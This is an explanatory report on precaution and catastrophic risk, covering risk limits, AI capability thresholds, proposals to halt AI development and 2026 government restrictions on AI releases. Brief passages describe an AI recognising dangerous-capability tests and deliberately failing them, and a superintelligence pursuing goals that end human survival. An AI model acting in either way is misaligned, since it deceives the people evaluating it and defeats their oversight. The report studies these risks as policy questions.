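Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against worst cases for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And uncertainty, where probabilities cannot be assigned, differs from risk. Only the third is a reason to abandon expected harm, since the first two are reasons to calculate it properly and act on the result. For irreversible harms, Sunstein (2006),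 in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, suggests paying for an "option" to prevent the harm later. A government could, for example, pay to develop a way of halting a technology without halting it yet.

In 2024 Sunstein added a rough test for when to follow maximin, based on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that, compared with a ban, a new technology could bring benefits of $2 billion a year or a loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a country that can easily absorb the loss has good reason to allow the technology. The test needs no probabilities here because the possible gain is 200 times the possible loss. It helps much less when the technology could either cure most diseases or kill everyone.

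### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, but want a different rule for ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible. A gambler who loses everything, for example, can't keep playing to win it back. Repeated risks accumulate, so an activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time is more than 99% likely to cause it if repeated 50,000 times. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

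They also argue that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no benefit can outweigh. On this view, people who distrust scientific models should become more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

Taleb and colleagues would not apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power on a small scale, because an accident can do great harm but only locally, and engineers have studied the risks extensively. They would apply it to genetically modified (GM) crops, because modified plants can breed with wild ones and nobody could then separate them. In 2014 almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified, so a mistake could affect the food supply everywhere. Farmers have bred plants for thousands of years,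 but slowly and in many places, so that harmful varieties died out locally before they could spread.

Read reports in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe* that the Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on the precautionary principle in ruling against GM crops, and that scientists there and in the United States called the decision "anti-science". Sunstein says that the example of GM crops now looks "badly out of date", and that strict regulation could deprive people in extreme poverty of a cheap source of food.

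A technology's ability to spread is also weak evidence that it would cause ruin. A modified gene could reach every maize field in the world and do no harm. Taleb and colleagues use the potato famine of the 19th century to illustrate the danger of growing a single crop, but that famine happened without any genetic engineering. They answer that nobody can foresee all the ways a complex system might fail. That is true, but it applies to many other products that spread around the world.

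The mathematics has weaknesses too. Ruin becomes nearly certain only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't fall towards zero. A risk of 1 in 10,000 that people take once remains 1 in 10,000. Extinction would last forever, but humanity would probably have ended eventually anyway, so the loss may be enormous without being infinite. If the loss were infinite, a ban would also have an infinite expected loss, because it has some chance of contributing to ruin, for instance through a famine that leads to war. Two infinite expected losses can't be ranked, a problem Nordhaus raised against Weitzman's theorem. Taleb and colleagues avoid it by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life has survived trillions of natural variations, but this is itself a judgement about probability based on past events.

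### Is the principle incoherent?

A rule that puts avoiding catastrophe above everything else can conflict with other reasonable rules. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed this in 2006 with two formal versions of the precautionary principle. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, explains the proof and extends it. The first version says:

1. If one option is more likely than another to be fatal, choose the other.
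2. If both are equally likely to be fatal, they are equally good.

Suppose that two new sources of energy each have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. One has a 90% chance of providing cheap power and the other a 10% chance. Under the second clause, they are equally good. But it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely, other things being equal, so the first source must be better, which contradicts the second clause.

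Someone who favours precaution can drop the second clause and use the benefits to choose between tied options. Peterson's second version omits that clause but conflicts with a different condition, which is roughly that better chances of the good outcomes can offset a small enough rise in the chance of a fatal one. Anyone who gives catastrophe absolute priority will reject this condition, so they don't contradict themselves. But they must then turn down any benefit, however large, to avoid the slightest increase in the risk.

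Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's assumptions fail in the cases the principle is meant for, where people can't compare all the probabilities or rank all the outcomes. Stewart shows that the conflict remains even without those assumptions. The conflict is a serious problem for a strict rule about probabilities of catastrophe, but it does not affect the Rio wording, which does not rank options.

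### A principle that forbids every option

Sunstein argued in 2003 that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". If a government must avoid anything that might cause harm, including inaction, it can neither allow GM crops, which might damage the environment, nor ban them, which might leave people hungry. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some dangers and overlook others. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and focus on the dangers that come most easily to mind.

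Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions of it apply only to severe harm, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply works well for asbestos, since using a substitute was unlikely to cause a disaster. It is weaker for AI, because some people expect advanced AI to protect humanity from other catastrophes.

Neil Manson objects that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require precautions, then any catastrophe someone can imagine would require them. A ban on AI research, for instance, could end in a nuclear war between a country that enforces it and one that breaks it, and that possibility would require precautions against the ban.

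Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that it should apply only to realistic threats. This excludes pure fantasy, but Steel points out that it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection, because the principle still recommends both for and against a precaution whenever the precaution's own dangers are also realistic.

### Steel's reply

Steel keeps the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, and adds that precautions must be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

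Suppose a government adopts the rule "If a technology could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity, ban it". If a ban could plausibly kill as many, say by delaying a vaccine against a pandemic, the rule fails the consistency test. The government can then demand stronger evidence of danger, at a level that the technology meets and the ban doesn't. Or it can choose a milder response, such as compulsory safety tests, which could not plausibly kill a tenth of humanity. Steel's own example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The principle could not justify that war if no version of it could consistently recommend a pre-emptive war.

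This answers the charge that the principle forbids everything, but it reintroduces probabilities, at least in rough form. To apply the test, someone has to judge whether the evidence is stronger for one danger than for another. Steel also wants the response to match both the severity and the plausibility of the threat, which is close to weighing harm by its probability. David Resnik, who defends a similar principle, insists that plausibility differs from probability, because a threat can be plausible and almost certain not to happen. But if a government treats a plausible threat with a one in a billion chance like one with a one in ten chance, its precautions will not be proportionate in any useful sense.

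Sunstein notices that Gardiner's fourth condition also involves a judgment about probability, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it a very low probability. Steel's principle still differs from a calculation of expected harm because it can work with a ranking of the evidence instead of numbers. A government that follows it also can't wait indefinitely for better numbers.

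### Limits on risk

Many regulators set a limit on the probability of a given harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three billion hours without such a failure to confirm that an aircraft met the limit. Engineers can't test for that long, so they calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts.

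British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In between, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means that the operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. American nuclear regulators instead use their safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements.

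Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that most regulators had apparently copied their limits on acceptable risk from other industries or countries. Many accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million for an individual. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an event with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability considered unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances and 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

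The sceptics in the 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be about 1 in 64,000 a year. That falls between the two British nuclear limits, so a government applying them to AI would tolerate the risk only if developers kept reducing it as far as practicable. The concerned group's 20% is equivalent to about 1 in 345 a year, about 29 times the level that British regulators call unacceptable. But these limits were made for the risk to individuals, and a limit for the death of everyone at once would presumably be stricter. Both annual risks are more than ten billion times the 10⁻¹⁵ a year that Kent suggested for colliders.

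### Thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer study. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as giving instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm.

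Some researchers recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that its model leads to a deadly biological attack. If its analysts estimate that a model able to guide a beginner through every step would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, that ability becomes the capability threshold. Once tests show that a model has it, the company needs safeguards that cut the risk at least tenfold.

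Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them controls the total. Koessler and colleagues still think the estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and would have a company notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds the limit.

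Choosing a baseline for measuring risk is also difficult. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, some prefer to limit the risk that a model adds. But if each company assumes that its rivals will soon release something just as dangerous, each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk, and all of them can behave recklessly.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities. Murray and colleagues reported in December 2025 that companies' safety frameworks still defined them that way. The European Union's AI Act calls for measures that account for the severity and probability of risks from the most powerful general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice emphasises systematic risk modelling and covers four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks;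 harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

A company can test for a capability without estimating any probability, but whoever chose the threshold had to judge how dangerous that capability would be. The other rules also need some information about probability:

| Rule | What people need to know about probability |
|---|---|
| Rio wording | Whether there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, short of certainty |
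| Wingspread wording | Whether the developer has shown safety to the chosen standard |
| Maximin, with Gardiner's conditions | Which outcomes are realistic |
| Taleb and colleagues' rule against ruin | Whether the chance of global, irreversible harm is more than practically zero |
| Steel's proportionate precaution | Whether the evidence for the threat is stronger than the evidence that the precaution would do similar harm |
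| Capability threshold | Roughly how much danger the capability adds, when setting the threshold |
| Risk limit | Whether the probability is above or below the limit |
| Expected harm | A number, or a range narrow enough to rank the options |

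## Whether restriction would lower the risk

The effectiveness premise is about p₀ − p₁, which is how much a restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe. Banning a very dangerous technology may not help, because the ban may miss some developers and some of the work it stops may restart elsewhere.

### Partial compliance

Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. A restriction covers developers who account for a share c of that risk. A share d of their work then moves to developers the restriction doesn't reach, and it is k times as dangerous there. Small risks can simply be added up, so approximately

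p₀ − p₁ = p₀ × c × (1 − dk)

| Case | c | d | k | Fall in the risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 100% | 0 | – | 1 point | 80 million |
| A fifth of the risk is out of reach | 80% | 0 | – | 0.8 points | 64 million |
| Half of the stopped work moves | 80% | 50% | 1 | 0.4 points | 32 million |
| It moves to less careful developers | 80% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.2 points | 16 million |
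| It moves to much less careful ones | 80% | 50% | 2 | None | None |
| It moves to reckless ones | 80% | 50% | 3 | Rises by 0.4 points | 32 million lost |

The restriction does more good than harm only if dk is below 1, whatever the value of p₀. A higher p(doom) increases both the benefit of a good restriction and the harm of a counterproductive one.

The formula doesn't fit a technology that any determined developer will eventually finish. A partial ban only delays such a technology, and the value of the delay depends on what people do in the meantime. If each year of safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk, a two-year delay lowers a 10% risk to about 9%.

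### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long, because physics students would have rediscovered it.

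Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

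He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How it leads to devastation | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Atomic bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to do something hugely destructive | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
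| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead | A collider that makes a dangerous strangelet |

An accident can also result from competition. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait.

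Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. The first is to give up technological development. He supports this for particular lines of research but rejects it as a general solution, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. The second is to change people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from type 1 by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to destroy it. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a range that spans three orders and 5% of one that spans six.

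The other two are preventive policing and global governance. If one person in a million would use an easy weapon of mass destruction, that is 8,000 people today, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Such policing would not stop two states from fighting a nuclear war, so type 2a also requires an institution that can make states comply.

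### Surveillance as a catastrophic risk

Bostrom lists the dangers of these remedies. A despotic government could use them to prevent rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a black ball, and that surveillance would prevent nine-tenths of the resulting devastation but has a 5% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny. Surveillance would then make devastation 9 percentage points less likely and tyranny 5 points more likely. A tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow is an existential catastrophe, but civilisation could recover from many events that meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If only one devastation in five were permanent, surveillance would prevent 1.8 points of existential risk and add 5.

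Bostrom does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often miss both this and Bostrom's view that mass surveillance is necessary only for a case such as a virus that a single person could use to kill billions. If governments waited for such a virus before building a surveillance system, they might be too late, so Bostrom suggests that they could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely.

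Another objection is that the urn makes each invention a surprise, unconnected with the others. But researchers often know roughly what they are about to find, and biologists who learn how a virus enters cells also learn what a vaccine should target. Bostrom accepts that the plain urn is too simple, and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, with elastic bands between some of them, so that pulling out one brings others along. If inventions are linked in this way, people have some influence over the order in which they arrive.

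### Differential development

Differential development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom's examples include avoiding work on laser enrichment of uranium, which could make nuclear bombs easier to build, and improving systems that detect disease outbreaks. It can help even if people eventually invent every possible technology, because a defence is most useful if it arrives before the weapon.

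Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and the defence against it in eight, and that each year the technology exists without the defence carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Delaying the technology by a year and advancing the defence by a year leaves one year without a defence and a 5% risk. Delaying both by a year leaves the risk at 14%, so a general slowdown lowers the risk here only if it delays the technology more than the defence.

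Differential development is hard to apply to AI, because the same system can help attackers or defenders look for software flaws. Research that makes AI better at following instructions can also make it more profitable, which attracts investment in more powerful systems. Bostrom adds that differential development cannot solve the problem alone if attack remains easier than defence once both technologies are mature.

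### Earlier restraints

Scientists and governments have restrained dangerous research before, with mixed results:

| What people restricted | Who complied | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, 1974–75 | Apparently all the scientists involved | Safety rules replaced the pause, and no known disaster occurred |
| Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, under a treaty in force since 1975 | Most countries, as far as anyone knows, but not the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest such programme in history |
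| Making mirror-image bacteria, since 2024 | Scientists who had been working towards it, voluntarily | Nobody is known to have made one, and no treaty specifically forbids it |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. US funding rules followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them as experience accumulated. The pause is good evidence that researchers can restrain themselves for a few months, but weak evidence that restraint prevents disasters, since most of the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

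The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then expanded its own biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. The treaty probably still reduced the number of programmes, but signing it did not prove that a country had ended its own.

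Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria and funders not to fund attempts to do so. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. Restraint is unusually feasible here because the work is difficult, few laboratories could do it, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making a living cell. But compliance is voluntary, and restraint will be harder to maintain if the work becomes easy.

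AI developers have much more to gain by continuing than these biologists did, and even the flu researchers' voluntary pause of 2012 lasted only about a year. Nuclear weapons may be the best comparison for enforcement. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them, partly because of treaties but also because the materials are hard to make. Advanced AI chips are also hard to make, and large data centres are hard to hide, which would make both easier for inspectors to count.

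### The case for halting AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them directly, so they can't choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to have goals incompatible with human survival and to be capable of achieving them, which would leave nobody a second try. They propose a treaty that puts large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, possibly with a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. As a last resort, states would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

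On this view, stopping 80% of developers is nearly useless, because one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone. But it also gives every government a selfish reason to comply with restrictions, since the winner of the race would die too. A government that puts the risk at 95% has no reason to race, whereas one that puts it at 5% may accept that risk to build superintelligence before a rival does. The chance of a treaty therefore depends partly on whether governments agree about the danger.

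The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably. It does not claim that everyone would die. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, also wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He writes that other measures may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level".

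Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, asks only for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, not for a slowdown now. Its reasons are that AI may soon automate AI research and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives first-day counts of signatories that come to about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

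Soares called the letter's modest request "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, officials would close it immediately. But the modest request is probably why so many people signed the letter, including some who oppose a halt. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he would fight to make sure a pause did not last forever.

The signatories' request also makes sense if a delay would be more useful later than now. thezvi quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless because a one-year pause in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, and now thinks six extra months might be decisive. If he is right, a year's pause today could remove much more than 5% of the remaining risk, as long as researchers are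 allowed to keep using their current AI systems.

### Displacement, enforcement and concentrated power

Critics of a halt argue that less careful developers would take over. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose the risk is 10% if two companies race, 9% if one of them slows down, and 5% if both do. A company that slows down alone gives up its market to reduce the risk by one percentage point, while an agreement would reduce it by five. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), this is why the companies want a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

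Displacement is an argument against slowing down alone, but it supports a broad agreement. Dean Ball, who signed the letter while at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. But the fear of losing to a rival makes such an agreement harder to reach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter, and in the same week he warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States.

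An agreement would also need a trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. With a trigger, nobody has to give up safe progress, but an AI may be able to recognise the tests and deliberately fail them. Enforcement also gets harder over time. As chips and methods improve, training a given model takes fewer chips, so a fixed limit on computing power gradually stops working. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also forbid research into more efficient methods.

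In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that restricting AI gives whoever enforces the rules power over a technology that may be worth more than any other. They argued that keeping AI in a few hands also creates single points of failure and leaves society unprepared if the technology spreads anyway. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, they would stop AI-written phishing mainly with email filters and browsers, because a model writing an email has no information that shows whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Resilience protects against harm from any developer's AI, including those who ignore a treaty, so it still works if restrictions push development elsewhere.

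Filters and backups can limit a cyberattack, but Krueger replies that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a catastrophe probably needs many smaller failures first, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. Resilience is therefore a good answer to misuse by people and to gradual failures, but a poor one to a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about which of these is more likely. A government can also combine resilience with restriction by improving its defences while it negotiates a treaty.

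### What governments did in 2026

In a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a later date thought companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

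Two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut the models down for everyone. The order did not count for the forecast because the models were already public.

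The government acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports an official's claim that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the order. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, p₀ and p₁ were almost equal for this danger, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the company restored access to Fable 5 from 1 July.

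Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities. This is closer to what the forecasters had in mind. All of this happened even though the president's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review, with no licences (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

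These measures show that a government can stop a release within hours, but they cover only part of the risk. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review plan was to exempt cheaper open models. Limits on release also do nothing about models that companies use internally. One of the two OpenAI models in the July attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

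Critics of concentrated power could also point to these measures as an example. Just Security warned that the National Security Agency could use a secret procedure to decide which models the order covers, and that the government and a few "trusted partners" might then keep a model to themselves indefinitely. In October the framework for the reviews was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

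International action went less far. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so they have almost no direct effect on the risk from a race. The incident channel could still matter later, because a treaty limiting the pace of development would need a way for the two governments to report accidents and question each other about them.

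## What restriction costs

In the inequality for restriction, B stands for the benefits that people give up. These are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people who lose them. If a regulator approves a drug that kills patients, their families know whom to blame. But if the regulator holds back a good drug for five years, patients die of their disease in the meantime, and their families may never hear that a treatment existed. The losses from banning a technology at an early stage are even harder to see, because nobody knows which cures it would have led to.

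For AI, B could be very large. The forum essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI that can replace human labour raises economic growth tenfold, most later progress will depend on it, and stopping AI would stop most other technologies too. B also depends on how much a restriction covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications, so people would lose only what more capable systems would have added.

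### Risks traded for other risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society that demands proof of safety before it tries anything ends up less safe. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than while sitting down, but regular running lowers the overall risk. Someone who avoided every short-term danger would lose that protection. Wildavsky preferred trial and error, in which people learn from small mistakes. He also thought that wealth makes a society safer because it pays for things like hospitals and solid buildings. People can learn only from errors they survive, so his argument is strongest for technologies that cause small accidents before large ones.

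John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) classifies the new dangers that a precaution can create:

| Type | Who bears the new risk | Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | The same people | The same | Farmers replace a banned pesticide with an equally poisonous one |
| Substitution | The same people | Different | Aspirin prevents a heart attack but causes bleeding |
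| Transfer | Other people | The same | A flood wall sends the water to the next town |
| Transformation | Other people | Different | A pesticide that spares wildlife poisons farm workers |

The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes a tradeoff of this kind in energy policy. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear power led to more use of coal, even though opponents of nuclear power had not campaigned for coal. The mistake was to assume that the rest of society would stay the same while a technology was held back.

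Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to enhance human beings, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. He argued that decision-makers should count lost opportunities as well as dangers, and judge both by scientific evidence instead of public fears. He also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, the reverse of the Wingspread rule. Decision-makers can count the losses on both sides without assigning a burden of proof, and anyone who accepts the decision premise already has to count them.

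### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving it had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade.

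Critics dispute that golden rice was ready for approval. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and developers did not have a much richer one until 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the rice for farmers, reported that it yielded less in field trials than local varieties. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover concluded that such problems, more than activists, had kept it off the market. Supporters reply that strict rules for GM crops had slowed the breeding. The Philippines approved planting in 2021, and an appeals court there stopped it in 2024, so at least the latest delay is due to restriction.

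The 1.4 million years is therefore probably too high an estimate of the loss from restriction. B should include only the benefits that would have arrived without the restriction, which people usually can't observe.

Even the full figure is small compared with the loss from human extinction. If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left, extinction would take away 320 billion years of life, so reducing its probability by 1 in 230,000 would make up for the loss from the delay. This defends the delay only if someone shows that it reduced the risk by that much. Restricting AI could also lose more years of life than delaying one crop, because AI might speed up all of medicine.

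### Growth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. In his first model, each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years,

consumption = c₀e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Another year is worthwhile as long as

g ≥ δ × v(c)

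where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Suppose that g is 10%. If δ is 2%, the expected loss from the first year is 2% × 6 = 12% of consumption, which exceeds the gain, so people should never start. If δ is 1%, the loss is 6%, and they should continue until v reaches 10.

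As people get richer, v rises because they care less about an extra dollar and will pay more of them for a year of life. The speed of this rise depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls (the same quantity as η in Weitzman's theorem). With δ at 1%, the best choices are:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
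| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, doubling δ from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to not using the AI at all. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up". Published estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than a factor of two, so a government can't use the model to choose a policy. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

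The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In an extreme version, it makes consumption infinite immediately. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
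| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little when γ is 2 or more. In the model with γ at 2, death has a value of 0, an average American life today has a value of 6, and a life with infinite consumption has a value of 7. An immediate jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of death of at most 1/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would gradually provide much of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

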